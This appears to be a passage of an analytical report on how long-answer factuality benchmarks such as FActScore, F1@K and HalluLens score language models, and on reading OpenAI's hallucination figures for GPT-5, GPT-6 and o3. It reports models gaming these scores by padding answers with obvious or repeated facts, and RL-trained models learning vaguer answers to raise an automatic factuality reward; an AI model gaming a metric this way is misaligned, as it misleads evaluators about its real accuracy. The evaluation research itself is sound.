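To see how far this could go, they wrote a few empty biographies and used them as examples to generate many more with Mistral-7B, a small model. Some stated only obvious facts about the person, and others repeated or reworded one easy fact. They then trained Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model, to write in these styles when given the ordinary biography prompt.

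| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 beat the normal version of Mistral by 28 points while giving readers almost no information. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, possibly because a model must get at least one fact about a person right before it can repeat it.

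In another test, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies and made about half of the supported claims false. With enough padding, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals.

Their correction, Core, filters the claims before anything is checked:

1. It gives each claim a weight based on how surprising it is, given trivial statements such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". Claims that follow from those statements drop out.
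2. It never keeps two claims if one of them implies the other.
3. Within these limits, it selects the set of claims with the largest total weight, and the checker calculates precision on that set.

Core lowered the score of Mistral's normal biographies by 4 points and that of its obvious-fact biographies by 47, which correctly ranked the normal ones higher. The damaged biographies no longer scored higher than the originals, however much padding they contained.

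Padding mattered less on other subjects. On medical questions, normal answers scored 83.4%, and adding obvious statements raised the score by only 0.2 points. Core also relies on other models to judge whether one claim implies another, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it prevents every form of gaming. The resulting score still measures precision, so Core isn't meant to stop a model from declining to write about obscure people or leaving out doubtful claims.

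### Adding recall with F1@K

A different response is to reward a text for how much correct information it contains. In 2024, Google DeepMind released LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that call for long answers, and SAFE, a program that checks them. (OpenAI later used prompts from both LongFact and FActScore to test GPT-5.)

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) explains that SAFE, unlike FActScore, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, discards irrelevant claims and looks up the rest with Google Search. Fewer true claims should therefore fail just because they are missing from a Wikipedia page, but SAFE is slow and expensive when answers contain hundreds of claims.

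The score that goes with SAFE is F1@K, where K is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. As *VERISCORE* (2024) sets it out, for a response with n claims, s of them supported:

- precision P = s/n
- recall R = s/K, or 1 if s is greater than K
- F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if no claim is supported.

Like SimpleQA's F-score, this is a harmonic mean, so a response needs both high precision and high recall to score well. Suppose text A has 20 claims, 18 of them supported, and text B has 60 claims, 48 of them supported. Precision is then 0.90 for A and 0.80 for B.

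| K | F1@K for text A | F1@K for text B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

At K = 15, both texts have full recall, and A scores higher because it has better precision. At K = 30, A's recall is only 18/30, or 0.60, so B scores higher despite having 12 unsupported claims to A's 2. B moves ahead at K = 21. The choice of K therefore reflects how much detail the reader wants. Someone who wants a paragraph would prefer A, and someone collecting material for a long article might prefer B.

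F1@K also has the loophole found in SimpleQA's F-score. When s is below K, the formula simplifies to 2s/(n + K), so an extra claim raises the score, on average, whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current F1@K. At K = 30, any additional claim with more than a 36% chance of being supported would raise text A's score on average. Once a text has K supported claims, the score depends only on precision, so a further claim raises it on average only if its chance of being supported is higher than the text's current precision.

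F1@K doesn't prevent padding either. Its recall counts supported claims regardless of which facts they cover, so obvious or repeated statements can raise both precision and recall if the checker marks them as supported. When Jiang and colleagues scored their padded biographies with SAFE, obvious facts raised precision from 61.7% to 84.8%.

### Who chooses K?

Evaluators set K in different ways. *FactAlign* (2024) uses K = 100 for LongFact prompts that ask for as many details and examples as possible. A high target suits that instruction, but the results are weak evidence of how a model performs when someone wants a short answer.

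*VERISCORE* sets K separately for each type of prompt, at the median number of claims across all tested models' responses. This avoids choosing K arbitrarily, but it makes each model's score depend on the other models. If adding several wordy models to the test raised the median from 15 to 30, text B would overtake text A even though neither text had changed.

*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) calls preset targets "inherently brittle" because the right number of facts depends on the question and the reader's needs. Its method instead retrieves documents about the topic, extracts a list of facts and measures how many the response covers. It can also give more weight to important facts.

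On 200 LongFact prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o mini about 38. Gemini covered 44.4% of the reference facts and GPT-4o mini 42.6%, so Gemini's roughly 22 extra claims added less than two points of recall. Its precision was 10 points lower, at 28.6% compared with 38.6%. Unlike a count of supported claims, this method measures whether additional claims cover what the reader needed, at least for the facts on the list. However, the lists averaged only 7.4 facts per LongFact prompt, and the results depend on which documents the search finds.

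*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) introduces GAMUT, a benchmark that also starts from a list of what an answer should contain, but penalises errors more than omissions. A response scores 1 point for each item it gets right, 0.5 for a partly right item, 0 for a missing one and −2 for one it contradicts. Each contradicted item also counts twice in the denominator. With ten equally important items, a response that gets six right scores 0.6 if it omits the other four, and (6 − 8)/(6 + 8), or about −0.14, if it contradicts them. As with the penalty scores for short questions, the evaluator chooses the −2.

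### Reporting refusals, precision and recall separately

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) publish the separate figures as well as a combined score in *HalluLens*. Their LongWiki test asks 250 questions that need at least a paragraph to answer, such as what effects Cyclone Bejisa had on Réunion. They generate the questions from Wikipedia pages, which they assume the models saw in training, and leave out the most obscure pages. Because every question has an answer on Wikipedia, they call any refusal a "false refusal". Precision, recall and F1@32 cover only the questions that a model answered.

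The table shows 8 of the 13 models. The last column multiplies F1@32 by the share of questions answered, so that a refusal counts as zero.

| Model | False refusals | Precision | Recall@32 | F1@32 | F1@32 with refusals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 71.0% | 84.9% | 75.8% | 75.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 8.9% | 56.9% | 74.4% | 62.0% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.5% | 52.8% | 74.1% | 60.1% | 59.8% |
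| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.7% | 52.4% | 75.5% | 60.0% | 59.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.7% | 65.2% | 59.0% | 58.5% | 53.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 6.9% | 57.0% | 65.0% | 58.5% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.7% | 45.4% | 64.0% | 51.0% | 39.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.1% | 39.5% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 46.0% |

Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet tied on F1@32 because Haiku's claims were more accurate but Sonnet gave more supported ones. Setting K below 32 would probably put Haiku ahead, while setting it higher would probably favor Sonnet. GPT-4o had the best precision and recall of all 13 models and almost never refused, so its first place doesn't depend on how we weight precision, recall and refusal rate.

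Counting refusals as zero also changes the ranking of several other models. Llama-3.1-405B falls from second to fourth, behind two much smaller models, and Llama-3.1-8B drops below Mistral-7B. The automatic checker matched human judgements on only 76.8% of claims, so small gaps between scores warrant caution.

Scoring a refusal as zero may also be too harsh. A model can fail to learn something that was in its training data, and refusing is then honest. Bang and colleagues' questions can't distinguish these refusals from those where the model knew enough to answer. The 8B model is 5 points ahead of Mistral if its refusals are left out, but 6.5 points behind if they count as failures.

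## Does a lower error rate mean truer answers or fewer claims?

Developers often report progress on long answers as a percentage drop in errors. A model can reduce its errors by getting more of its claims right or by making fewer claims. An error rate counted per response mixes the two, because a shorter answer has fewer chances to be wrong. Readers need the number of claims to separate them, and can work it out for two of the GPT-5 models and the two models those replaced.

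### GPT-5 in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI compared the four models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The fast model gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o, and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking replaced o3. All four could browse the web. Another language model then picked out the factual claims in each response and looked for major and minor errors.

The first three columns of figures below come from an OpenAI chart. The last two follow from them if every claim is either right or wrong. For example, 87.1% of GPT-4o's claims were right, and its average response had 6.8 right claims. The average response therefore had 6.8/0.871, or 7.8, claims in total, of which about 1 was wrong.

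| Model | Wrong claims, share of all claims | Responses with a major error | Right claims per response | All claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 0.34 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 6.5 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 7.8 | 1.01 |

Both new models made fewer claims than their predecessors, so their errors per response fell by more than their errors per claim.

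| Change from the older model | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims, share of all claims | −26% | −65% |
| All claims per response | −16% | −15% |
| Wrong claims per response | −38% | −70% |
| Responses with a major error | −44% | −78% |
| Right claims per response | −13% | −6% |

If gpt-5-main had kept its own error rate but made as many claims as GPT-4o, its average response would have contained 0.75 wrong claims, compared with GPT-4o's 1.01. By this calculation, better accuracy explains about two-thirds of the total drop in wrong claims per response, and making fewer claims explains the rest. If the effect of making fewer claims is counted first, accuracy explains 57% of the drop. For gpt-5-thinking, accuracy explains between 79% and 93%, depending on which effect is counted first.

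Per 100 responses, gpt-5-main made 38 fewer wrong claims than GPT-4o but also 90 fewer right ones. The change from o3 to gpt-5-thinking looks much better, with 78 fewer wrong claims and 50 fewer right ones. These counts give central and trivial facts equal weight, so they don't show whether the lost claims mattered to users.

Length has little effect on the comparison between gpt-5-thinking and GPT-4o, because the two made nearly the same number of claims. The newer model made slightly more correct claims and a third as many wrong ones.

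In the chart, a claim from o3 was slightly less likely to be wrong than one from GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%), but a response from o3 was more likely to contain a major error (22.0% against 20.6%). This may be because o3's responses were longer, or because a larger share of its errors were major. Differences this small could also be chance.

All of these figures depend on the automatic grader. When people independently checked claims it had extracted, they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch errors people had missed.

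Even so, 75% agreement is low for this purpose. Someone who marked every claim as true would agree with the grader on 87% of GPT-4o's claims. Either the people checked a sample with an unusually large share of suspect claims, or they often disagreed with the grader about ordinary ones. OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the sample.

Some kinds of grading error would not change which model has the lower error rate. If the grader missed half of every model's errors, the percentage drops would stay the same. If it wrongly flagged 3% of every model's true claims, the real error rates would be about 1.5% for gpt-5-thinking and 10% for o3, a drop of 85% instead of 65%. A grader that was more lenient towards one model's writing style would distort the comparison more.

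### The chance of at least one error

If errors are independent and each claim has probability e of being false, the chance of at least one falsehood in k claims is 1 − (1 − e)^k. When e is 1%, this is about 10% for 10 claims and 39% for 50. A model that halves its error rate but makes twice as many claims is about as likely to include a falsehood as before, since 100 claims at 0.5% also give about 39%.

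The formula gives a rough estimate of how much making fewer claims contributed to gpt-5-main's 44% drop in responses with a major error. For GPT-4o, a 20.6% chance of a major error in 7.8 claims implies a chance of about 2.9% per claim. At that rate, a response with gpt-5-main's 6.5 claims would have a 17.5% chance of a major error, but the actual figure was 11.6%. So fewer claims alone could account for about a third of the nine-percentage-point drop. The rest reflects a fall in the rate of major errors per claim, to about 1.9%.

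Shorter responses account for much less of gpt-5-thinking's lower error rate. Cutting o3's responses to the same length would have reduced the share with a major error from 22.0% to about 19%, still far above gpt-5-thinking's 4.8%.

These estimates assume that errors are independent, which is rarely true. Suppose a model writes 100 biographies of 10 claims each, and 10 of the 1,000 claims are false, for an error rate of 1% per claim. If each false claim is in a different biography, 10% of the biographies contain an error. If all 10 are in the same biography because the model confused two people with the same name, only 1% of the biographies do.

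Errors also cluster when some subjects are harder than others. If a model has no errors on half of its subjects and a 2% error rate on the other half, its average is still 1%. But about 32% of its 50-claim responses would contain a falsehood, compared with the 39% that the formula gives for a uniform 1% error rate.

The formula can also understate the risk of long answers. It uses the same error rate for every claim, but a model's later claims tend to be less accurate than its earlier ones.

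### Which claims disappear

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* studied this in controlled experiments on response length and found that longer responses had lower factual precision. It tested three possible explanations:

- **Error propagation**: an early mistake leads to later ones.
- **Long context**: the model becomes less accurate as the text it has already written grows.
- **Facts exhaustion**: the model uses up the facts it knows well and turns to ones it knows less well.

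In these experiments, facts exhaustion was the main cause. Min and colleagues had suggested both error propagation and something close to facts exhaustion to explain why accuracy fell towards the end of biographies.

If a model states its most reliable facts first, a shorter answer will usually have a lower error rate per claim as well as fewer errors in total. The rate per claim therefore doesn't fully correct for length. A model can lower this rate by stopping before the doubtful claims, just as it can lower its error rate per answer by skipping hard questions.

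Leaving out doubtful claims could explain all of gpt-5-main's improvement. Its average response had 1.3 fewer claims than GPT-4o's, including 0.4 fewer false ones. A model with the same knowledge as GPT-4o could match those figures by dropping one claim in six, if about 30% of the dropped claims were false. Since 13% of GPT-4o's claims were false overall, the model would need only a modest ability to identify doubtful claims. The figures don't establish that gpt-5-main did this, but it could have produced them without knowing or finding anything that GPT-4o didn't.

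The same explanation is less plausible for gpt-5-thinking. To match it just by making fewer claims, o3 would have to drop 70% of its wrong claims but only 6% of its right ones. It seems more likely that gpt-5-thinking replaced many false claims with true ones. Better searching may have helped, since OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models to browse effectively as well as to make fewer errors when answering from memory.

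Readers often want a model to leave out doubtful claims, but a developer who rewards only precision can make it leave out too much. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning to raise an automatic factuality score learned to give less detailed or less relevant answers.

They then designed a reward that combined precision, level of detail and relevance to the question. Across six tests of long answers, the resulting reasoning model's hallucination rate was 23.1 percentage points lower on average, and its answers were 23% more detailed. They found no loss of overall helpfulness.

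Shorter answers can't explain a lower error rate if the answers also became more detailed. But the model may have replaced doubtful facts with safer ones, which would raise both precision and the number of correct claims without any new knowledge. The reward for relevance makes it harder to use filler for this, but the model could still use well-known facts that answer the question.

### The tests on FActScore and LongFact prompts

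OpenAI reported its largest gain for GPT-5 on public prompts that ask for long answers. These were FActScore's requests for biographies and LongFact's questions about specific objects and broad concepts. Both with and without browsing, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on each set of prompts.

To grade a response, the model o3 first listed the relevant claims in it, leaving out repetitions. Other instances of o3 then took the claims in groups of ten, searched the web up to three times per claim, and marked each one true, false or unsure.

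OpenAI therefore used o3 to grade both o3's answers and those of its successor, GPT-5. If o3 tended to accept its own mistakes, the results would understate o3's error rate and so understate GPT-5's improvement. The results also aren't comparable with ordinary FActScores. FActScore counts a claim against a model if Wikipedia doesn't support it, whereas o3 marked a claim false only if it found evidence against it.

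The number of claims also depends on how finely the grader divides the text. In an example from the instructions, o3 has to split two sentences about Barack Obama into six claims, with "politician" and "attorney" counted separately. If one date were false, the error rate would be 1 in 6, or 1 in 5 if the grader combined the two occupations.

Readers can't tell whether a lower error rate comes from greater accuracy or shorter answers unless they know the number of claims, as they do for the ChatGPT conversations. Suppose a model writes an answer with 40 claims, 6 of them false, for an error rate of 15%. If it corrects five of the false claims, the rate falls to 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If it deletes those five instead, the rate falls to 1 in 35, or 2.9%. The two rates are almost the same, although the corrected answer contains five more true claims.

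A model can also avoid errors on these tests by saying it doesn't know. When a model had no browsing tool, o3 was instructed to ignore statements such as "no reliable information is available". A response that said only this would contribute no claims, so it wouldn't affect an error rate calculated over all claims.

A good part of the fivefold drop without browsing probably comes from how gpt-5-thinking chooses which facts to include. On SimpleQA, the two models were almost equally accurate, and gpt-5-thinking gave only modestly fewer wrong answers than o3. If they know about the same amount, gpt-5-thinking must have used that knowledge better in long answers. A model writing a biography can choose which facts to mention, whereas each SimpleQA question tests one particular fact.

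SimpleQA is an imperfect guide here because a biography draws on many easier facts. The newer model might have learned more of those. It might also make fewer mistakes on facts that both models have learned, which would be a real improvement in accuracy even without any added knowledge.

### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6

OpenAI later reported the same kind of progress using different measures. In its GPT-5.2 launch announcement, it said that responses with errors were 30% less common than for GPT-5.1 on a set of ChatGPT queries. The models used a search tool and the highest available reasoning effort.

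In GPT-5.2's system card, OpenAI measured errors per claim and the share of responses with a major error, and found that the model was on par with its predecessors or slightly better. This result is more modest than the announcement's, but both can be right because the announcement doesn't limit its figure to major errors. Still, someone who read only the system card would get a very different impression of the model from someone who read only the announcement.

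OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. It reported that, compared with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false and its responses were 18% less likely to contain any error.

Longer answers could explain why the improvement per response was smaller. If GPT-5.4 made about a fifth more claims per response, that would roughly account for the difference between the two figures. But the figures could also differ without any change in length if GPT-5.2 was wrong often enough, because correcting one or two of several false claims still leaves a response with an error. Under the independence formula, this would explain the whole gap if about 79% of GPT-5.2's responses contained an error, which is possible on prompts chosen because earlier answers had been wrong.

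The gap was wider for the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 tended to make more claims per response.

Taken literally, a 23% increase in the chance of being correct is possible only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct. OpenAI may instead have meant that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% less likely to be false, as in its description of GPT-5.4. In that case, GPT-5.5 would need to have made roughly a fifth to a quarter more claims to produce a drop of only 3% per response. Its average answer would then have contained almost as many false claims as GPT-5.4's, and more true ones.

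The response rate exaggerated gpt-5-main's gain in accuracy because that model gave shorter answers, but hid most of GPT-5.5's gain because GPT-5.5 gave longer ones.

OpenAI adjusts for length when it scores models on HealthBench, a test of health conversations. It estimated the effect of length on scores by running several models at different verbosity settings. It then deducted 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, and added points for shorter answers.

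The adjustment reversed the order of two models. Before it, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1, but GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, compared with 2,904 for GPT-5. After it, GPT-5 led by 57.7 to 50.9. A similar adjustment to the share of responses with an error would have to work in the opposite direction, making allowance for longer answers.

For the GPT-6 models, OpenAI describes only per-response measures. It recorded the share of responses with any error and how often a model repeated the particular error that a user had flagged. Saying less also lowers the second rate, since a model can't repeat a mistake about something it doesn't mention.

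This question matters most for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the smaller models in the family. OpenAI reports that both make substantially fewer factual errors than their GPT-5.6 counterparts, but their HealthBench answers were also shorter than their predecessors', by about 45% for Sol and 35% for Luna.

If Sol's answers shrank as much on the flagged conversations, brevity alone could have greatly reduced the share of responses containing an error. For example, if 40% of the older model's responses contained an error, removing 45% of the claims at random would reduce that share to about 25% under the independence formula, without making the remaining claims any more accurate.

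The shorter answers also scored lower on HealthBench. Sol's unadjusted score fell from 55.6 to 47.1, and its length-adjusted score fell from 57.0 to 53.2. OpenAI attributes the lower scores to answers that covered fewer of the details that count toward the score. It also notes that the answers were shorter than those it had used to calibrate the length adjustment, so the adjustment may not be fair at that length.

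GPT-6 Astra's lower error rate is harder to attribute to shorter answers. Its HealthBench answers averaged 1,760 characters, compared with 1,764 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its score was higher both before and after the adjustment. Health questions may not be typical of the flagged conversations, and answers of equal length can contain different numbers of claims. But if Astra's answers were also about as long as Sol's in those conversations, most of its improvement probably came from more accurate claims.

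## Did OpenAI's o3 fabricate more or only answer more?

In April 2025, OpenAI had given an explanation similar to the one for GPT-5.5 when its new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, had higher hallucination rates than the older o1. The new models' system card (OpenAI, 2025) reports results on PersonQA, an internal test of questions and publicly available facts about people. The hallucination rate was 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. But o3 was also the most accurate, at 59% against 47% for o1 and 36% for o4-mini.

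Many news reports led with the hallucination rates. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* said o3 hallucinated "about twice as often" as o1. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Sources* (2025) said o3's rate was more than twice o1's, and presented the result as part of a general rise in errors from reasoning systems. TechSpot described the increase as a reversal of the trend towards fewer hallucinations with each generation.

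In a blog post titled *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, Willison (2025) found the result interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines. He also noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of PersonQA. Without the number of questions, nobody outside the company can calculate how much of a gap might be due to chance.

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which increases the number of both accurate and inaccurate claims. It said the cause needed more research. The version of the system card that Willison quoted five days after the launch had only the PersonQA results. OpenAI later added SimpleQA results and described the effect there as minor.

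### What the card's figures divide by

The card describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers", but the right and wrong shares can't both be shares of attempts, because they add up to only 63% for o1, 92% for o3 and 84% for o4-mini. The SimpleQA table in the GPT-5 card has the same problem.

The sums alone don't rule out a mixed definition, in which accuracy is a share of all questions and the hallucination rate is a share of attempts. OpenAI's later results count against it. Under the mixed definition, gpt-5-thinking-mini's SimpleQA figures would mean that it abstained on about 70% of the questions, but Kalai and colleagues report 52%. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) also describes the hallucination rate on both tests as measuring whether the model answered the question incorrectly.

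So the card's hallucination rate is almost certainly the error rate per question. The last three columns below follow from the card's figures.

| Test and model | Accuracy | Error rate per question | Attempt rate | Error rate per answer | Error rate among failed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 63% | 25% | 30% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 92% | 36% | 80% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 84% | 57% | 75% |
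| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 91% | 48% | 83% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 100% | 51% | 100% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 99% | 80% | 99% |

On PersonQA, o3's error rate was 2.1 times o1's per question, 1.4 times per answer, and 2.7 times per question the model failed to answer correctly. "Twice as often" is therefore a fair description of how many false answers each model gave to the same set of questions. But it overstates how much less reliable an individual answer became, and understates how much more often o3 gave a false answer instead of declining when it lacked the right one.

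### What o3's extra answers were worth

Suppose that o3 attempted every question that o1 attempted, with the same results. The differences between the two models then come entirely from questions that o1 declined. For every 100 questions on PersonQA:

1. o1 attempted 63 and o3 attempted 92, so o3 gave 29 extra answers.
2. Right answers rose from 47 to 59, so 12 of the extra answers were right.
3. Wrong answers rose from 16 to 33, so 17 of the extra answers were wrong.
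4. The extra answers were therefore right 12/29, or about 41%, of the time.

By comparison, o1 was right on 75% of the questions it attempted. Because OpenAI rounded its figures, the 41% could be anything from 38% to 45%.

On SimpleQA, o3 gave 9 more answers per 100 questions than o1, 2 right and 7 wrong, for a success rate of about 22% on the extra answers. This estimate is much less certain, because rounding alone allows anything from 11% to 33% and o3's results varied between runs. The GPT-5 card later listed o3 at 54% right and 46% wrong on the same test. Compared with April's figures for o1, those results would make 7 of the 9 extra answers right, or 78%. SimpleQA is also poorly suited to measuring the effect, because o1 already attempted 91% of the questions, leaving few more for o3 to answer.

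*Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?*, a blog post from the weeks after the launch, also uses OpenAI's figures to argue that the newer models answer more questions and that the added answers are more often wrong than right. It concludes that OpenAI made the models overconfident. The PersonQA calculation supports the claim about the added answers, but they could still be worth having. o3 scores higher than o1 if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 (12/17) of a point. On the net score, which deducts a full point, o1 leads by 31 to 26.

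### Were the extra questions harder?

OpenAI's explanation that o3 answered more questions accounts for only part of the rise in errors, because o3's answers were also wrong more often than o1's. o3 attempted 92% of the questions. With o1's error rate per answer, it would have got about 23% of all questions wrong, but it got 33% wrong. By this calculation, answering more explains about 7 points of the 17-point rise, and the higher error rate per answer explains the other 10. If the change in error rate is counted first, the split reverses, with about 10 points from answering more and 7 from the error rate.

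This doesn't mean o3 knew less, because the questions o1 declined were probably harder than the ones it answered. If o1 had answered 29 more questions and got 41% of them right, its results would have matched o3's exactly.

An older result for o1 fits the same pattern. In February 2025, the GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025) gave o1 a PersonQA accuracy of 55% and a hallucination rate of 20%, so o1 had attempted 75% of the questions. In the April result, its attempt rate was 12 points lower, with right answers down 8 points and wrong answers down 4. Ordering the three results by attempt rate gives the following, assuming each set of attempted questions contains the one before.

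| Questions, per 100 | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 63 that o1 attempted in April | 47 | 16 | 75% |
| 12 more that o1 attempted in February | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| 17 more that only o3 attempted | 4 | 13 | 24% |

Each added group has a lower success rate, as it would if the models answered the easiest questions first. But the drop to 24% is steep, and the totals don't confirm that the groups are nested like this.

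The February figures also weaken the comparison in the headlines, putting o3's error rate per question at 1.65 times o1's instead of 2.1 times. By the same figures, o3's extra answers were right only 24% of the time instead of 41%. According to the April card, results for models already in use come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those at launch. But an 8-point drop in accuracy is more than slight, and OpenAI may also have changed the questions, the grader or the instructions. If the test changed, April's figures are the better comparison, since they presumably come from the same version of the test as o3's.

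### What the totals can't show

The 41% is based on the assumption that o3 did as well as o1 on the questions that both attempted. o3 could have done worse on some and better on others and still had the same totals. In all three invented cases below, o3 has 59 right answers, 33 wrong answers and 8 abstentions.

| What o1 did | o3 repeats o1's results | o3 also makes new mistakes | o3 also corrects old mistakes |
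|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 47 | 47 right | 40 right, 7 wrong | 47 right |
| Wrong on 16 | 16 wrong | 2 right, 14 wrong | 6 right, 10 wrong |
| Abstained on 37 | 12 right, 17 wrong, 8 abstentions | 17 right, 12 wrong, 8 abstentions | 6 right, 23 wrong, 8 abstentions |
| Success rate on the 29 extra answers | 41% | 59% | 21% |

In the middle case, o3 gives false answers to 7 questions that o1 answered correctly, so it is less reliable than o1 on the questions o1 attempted. Its extra answers are also more accurate than they first appeared. In the last case, o3 is more accurate than o1 on the questions both attempted but guesses poorly on the rest.

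In general, let L be the number of questions that o1 got right and o3 got wrong, and G the number that o1 got wrong and o3 got right. If o3 attempted everything that o1 did, then

success rate on the extra answers = (12 + L − G)/29.

The 41% figure therefore holds even if o3 didn't repeat every one of o1's results, as long as the losses and gains cancel out. But the totals barely limit L. As many as 33 of o1's 47 right answers could have turned into errors, if o3 got every other question it attempted right. A loss that large is very implausible, but a loss of 5 or 10 isn't, and even that would matter to anyone relying on o3 for facts that o1 had got right.

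To measure L and G, OpenAI would need to compare both models' grades on each question. It would also need to run each model several times, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If o1 contradicted its earlier right answers on 5 questions in 100 when run again, a similar number of changes between o1 and o3 would be little evidence that the models differ.

Even a question-by-question comparison wouldn't show whether o3's 12 extra right answers came from new knowledge, because o1 might have got those questions right too if it had answered them. OpenAI could find out by requiring o1 to answer the questions it declined, as Pan and colleagues do when they calculate their Refusal Index. If o1 got about 12 of the same 29 right, o3 would only be answering more often, but if o1 got 3 right, o3 would have more knowledge.

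Confidence scores would allow a comparison at the same attempt rate. To match o1, o3 would have to withhold its 29 least confident answers out of 92, including at least 17 of its 33 wrong ones. Withholding 29 answers at random would remove only about 10 errors, but a reasonably good confidence score might well remove 17. If it did, a user could get o1's reliability from o3 by hiding its least confident answers.

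The April card does not include these data. Outside researchers could have run the comparison on SimpleQA, whose questions are public, but the system the card covers is no longer in production, according to OpenAI.

### Answering without search

Six months before o3, OpenAI had found that its early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, abstained more on SimpleQA than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did. In *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), OpenAI suggested that these models might be using their reasoning to recognise when they didn't know an answer. But o3, also a reasoning model, answered almost every question on the same test, so training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will be cautious.

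OpenAI suggested another explanation after its joint tests with Anthropic. It had optimised its models for conditions in which they could browse the web, and the tests did not allow browsing. There is less need to train a model when to decline if it can normally look up the facts.

The PersonQA results in the April card were closed-book. When o3 could browse, it got 96.6% of the questions right and 2.4% wrong. It attempted 99% of them, so the low error rate came from having the answers, not from abstaining. The closed-book figure of 33% is therefore a poor guide to how often o3 misled people who used it with search on. It is more relevant to people who used the model without search or asked about facts that a search wouldn't find.

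The browsing explanation fits a model that only answers more, but it also fits one that has become worse at recalling facts because it usually searches for them. One example from the joint tests shows an error that a higher attempt rate can't explain. The question asked how certain allegations had affected a poet's career, but the allegations weren't real. o3 treated them as real and replied that they had no effect because the poet had died decades earlier. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also answered, but both corrected the premise. OpenAI reported that both of these non-reasoning models did better than o3 on that test of facts about people, which may differ from PersonQA.

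### o4-mini knew less

Answering more questions can't account for o4-mini's results. Compared with o1 on PersonQA, it attempted 21 more questions per 100, but gave 11 fewer right answers and 32 more wrong ones. If it had repeated o1's answers and added guesses on the questions o1 skipped, it would have had at least as many right answers as o1. So out of every 100 questions, o4-mini must have failed at least 11 that o1 got right.

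The evidence is even clearer on SimpleQA. Per 100 questions, o1 got 47 right, while o4-mini got 20 right and abstained on 1, so o4-mini must have given wrong answers to at least 26 of the questions o1 got right. The totals don't support the same conclusion about o3, which had more right answers than o1 on both tests.

OpenAI expected this result, since smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. It is fairer to compare o4-mini with o3-mini, the previous small reasoning model. The o3-mini system card from OpenAI (2025) gives PersonQA results for o3-mini and o1-mini, and the GPT-4.5 system card adds results for a much larger model that doesn't use a long chain of thought.

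| Model on PersonQA | Accuracy | Error rate per question | Attempt rate | Error rate per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 22% | 15% | 37% | 41% |
| o1-mini | 20% | 27% | 47% | 58% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 84% | 57% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 92% | 36% |
| GPT-4.5 | 78% | 19% | 97% | 20% |

Right and wrong answers both rose from o3-mini to o4-mini, as they did from o1 to o3. o4-mini answered about 48 more questions per 100 than o3-mini, and about 30% of those extra answers were right, again assuming that it repeated its predecessor's results on the questions both models answered. Its error rate per question more than tripled, while its error rate per answer rose from 41% to 57%.

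TechSpot included o3-mini among the older models that hallucinate less than o3. That is true per question, where o3-mini's error rate was less than half of o3's. But o3-mini declined nearly two-thirds of the questions, and the answers it gave were wrong slightly more often than o3's.

TechSpot also put GPT-4o on that list, but that claim is harder to check. The GPT-4.5 card gives GPT-4o a PersonQA hallucination rate of 52%, well above o3's. But the o3-mini card lists the same accuracy and hallucination rate for "GPT 4o-mini", and Techzine quotes a rate of 30% for GPT-4o from the GPT-4.5 card. OpenAI may have put one model's figures under another's name.

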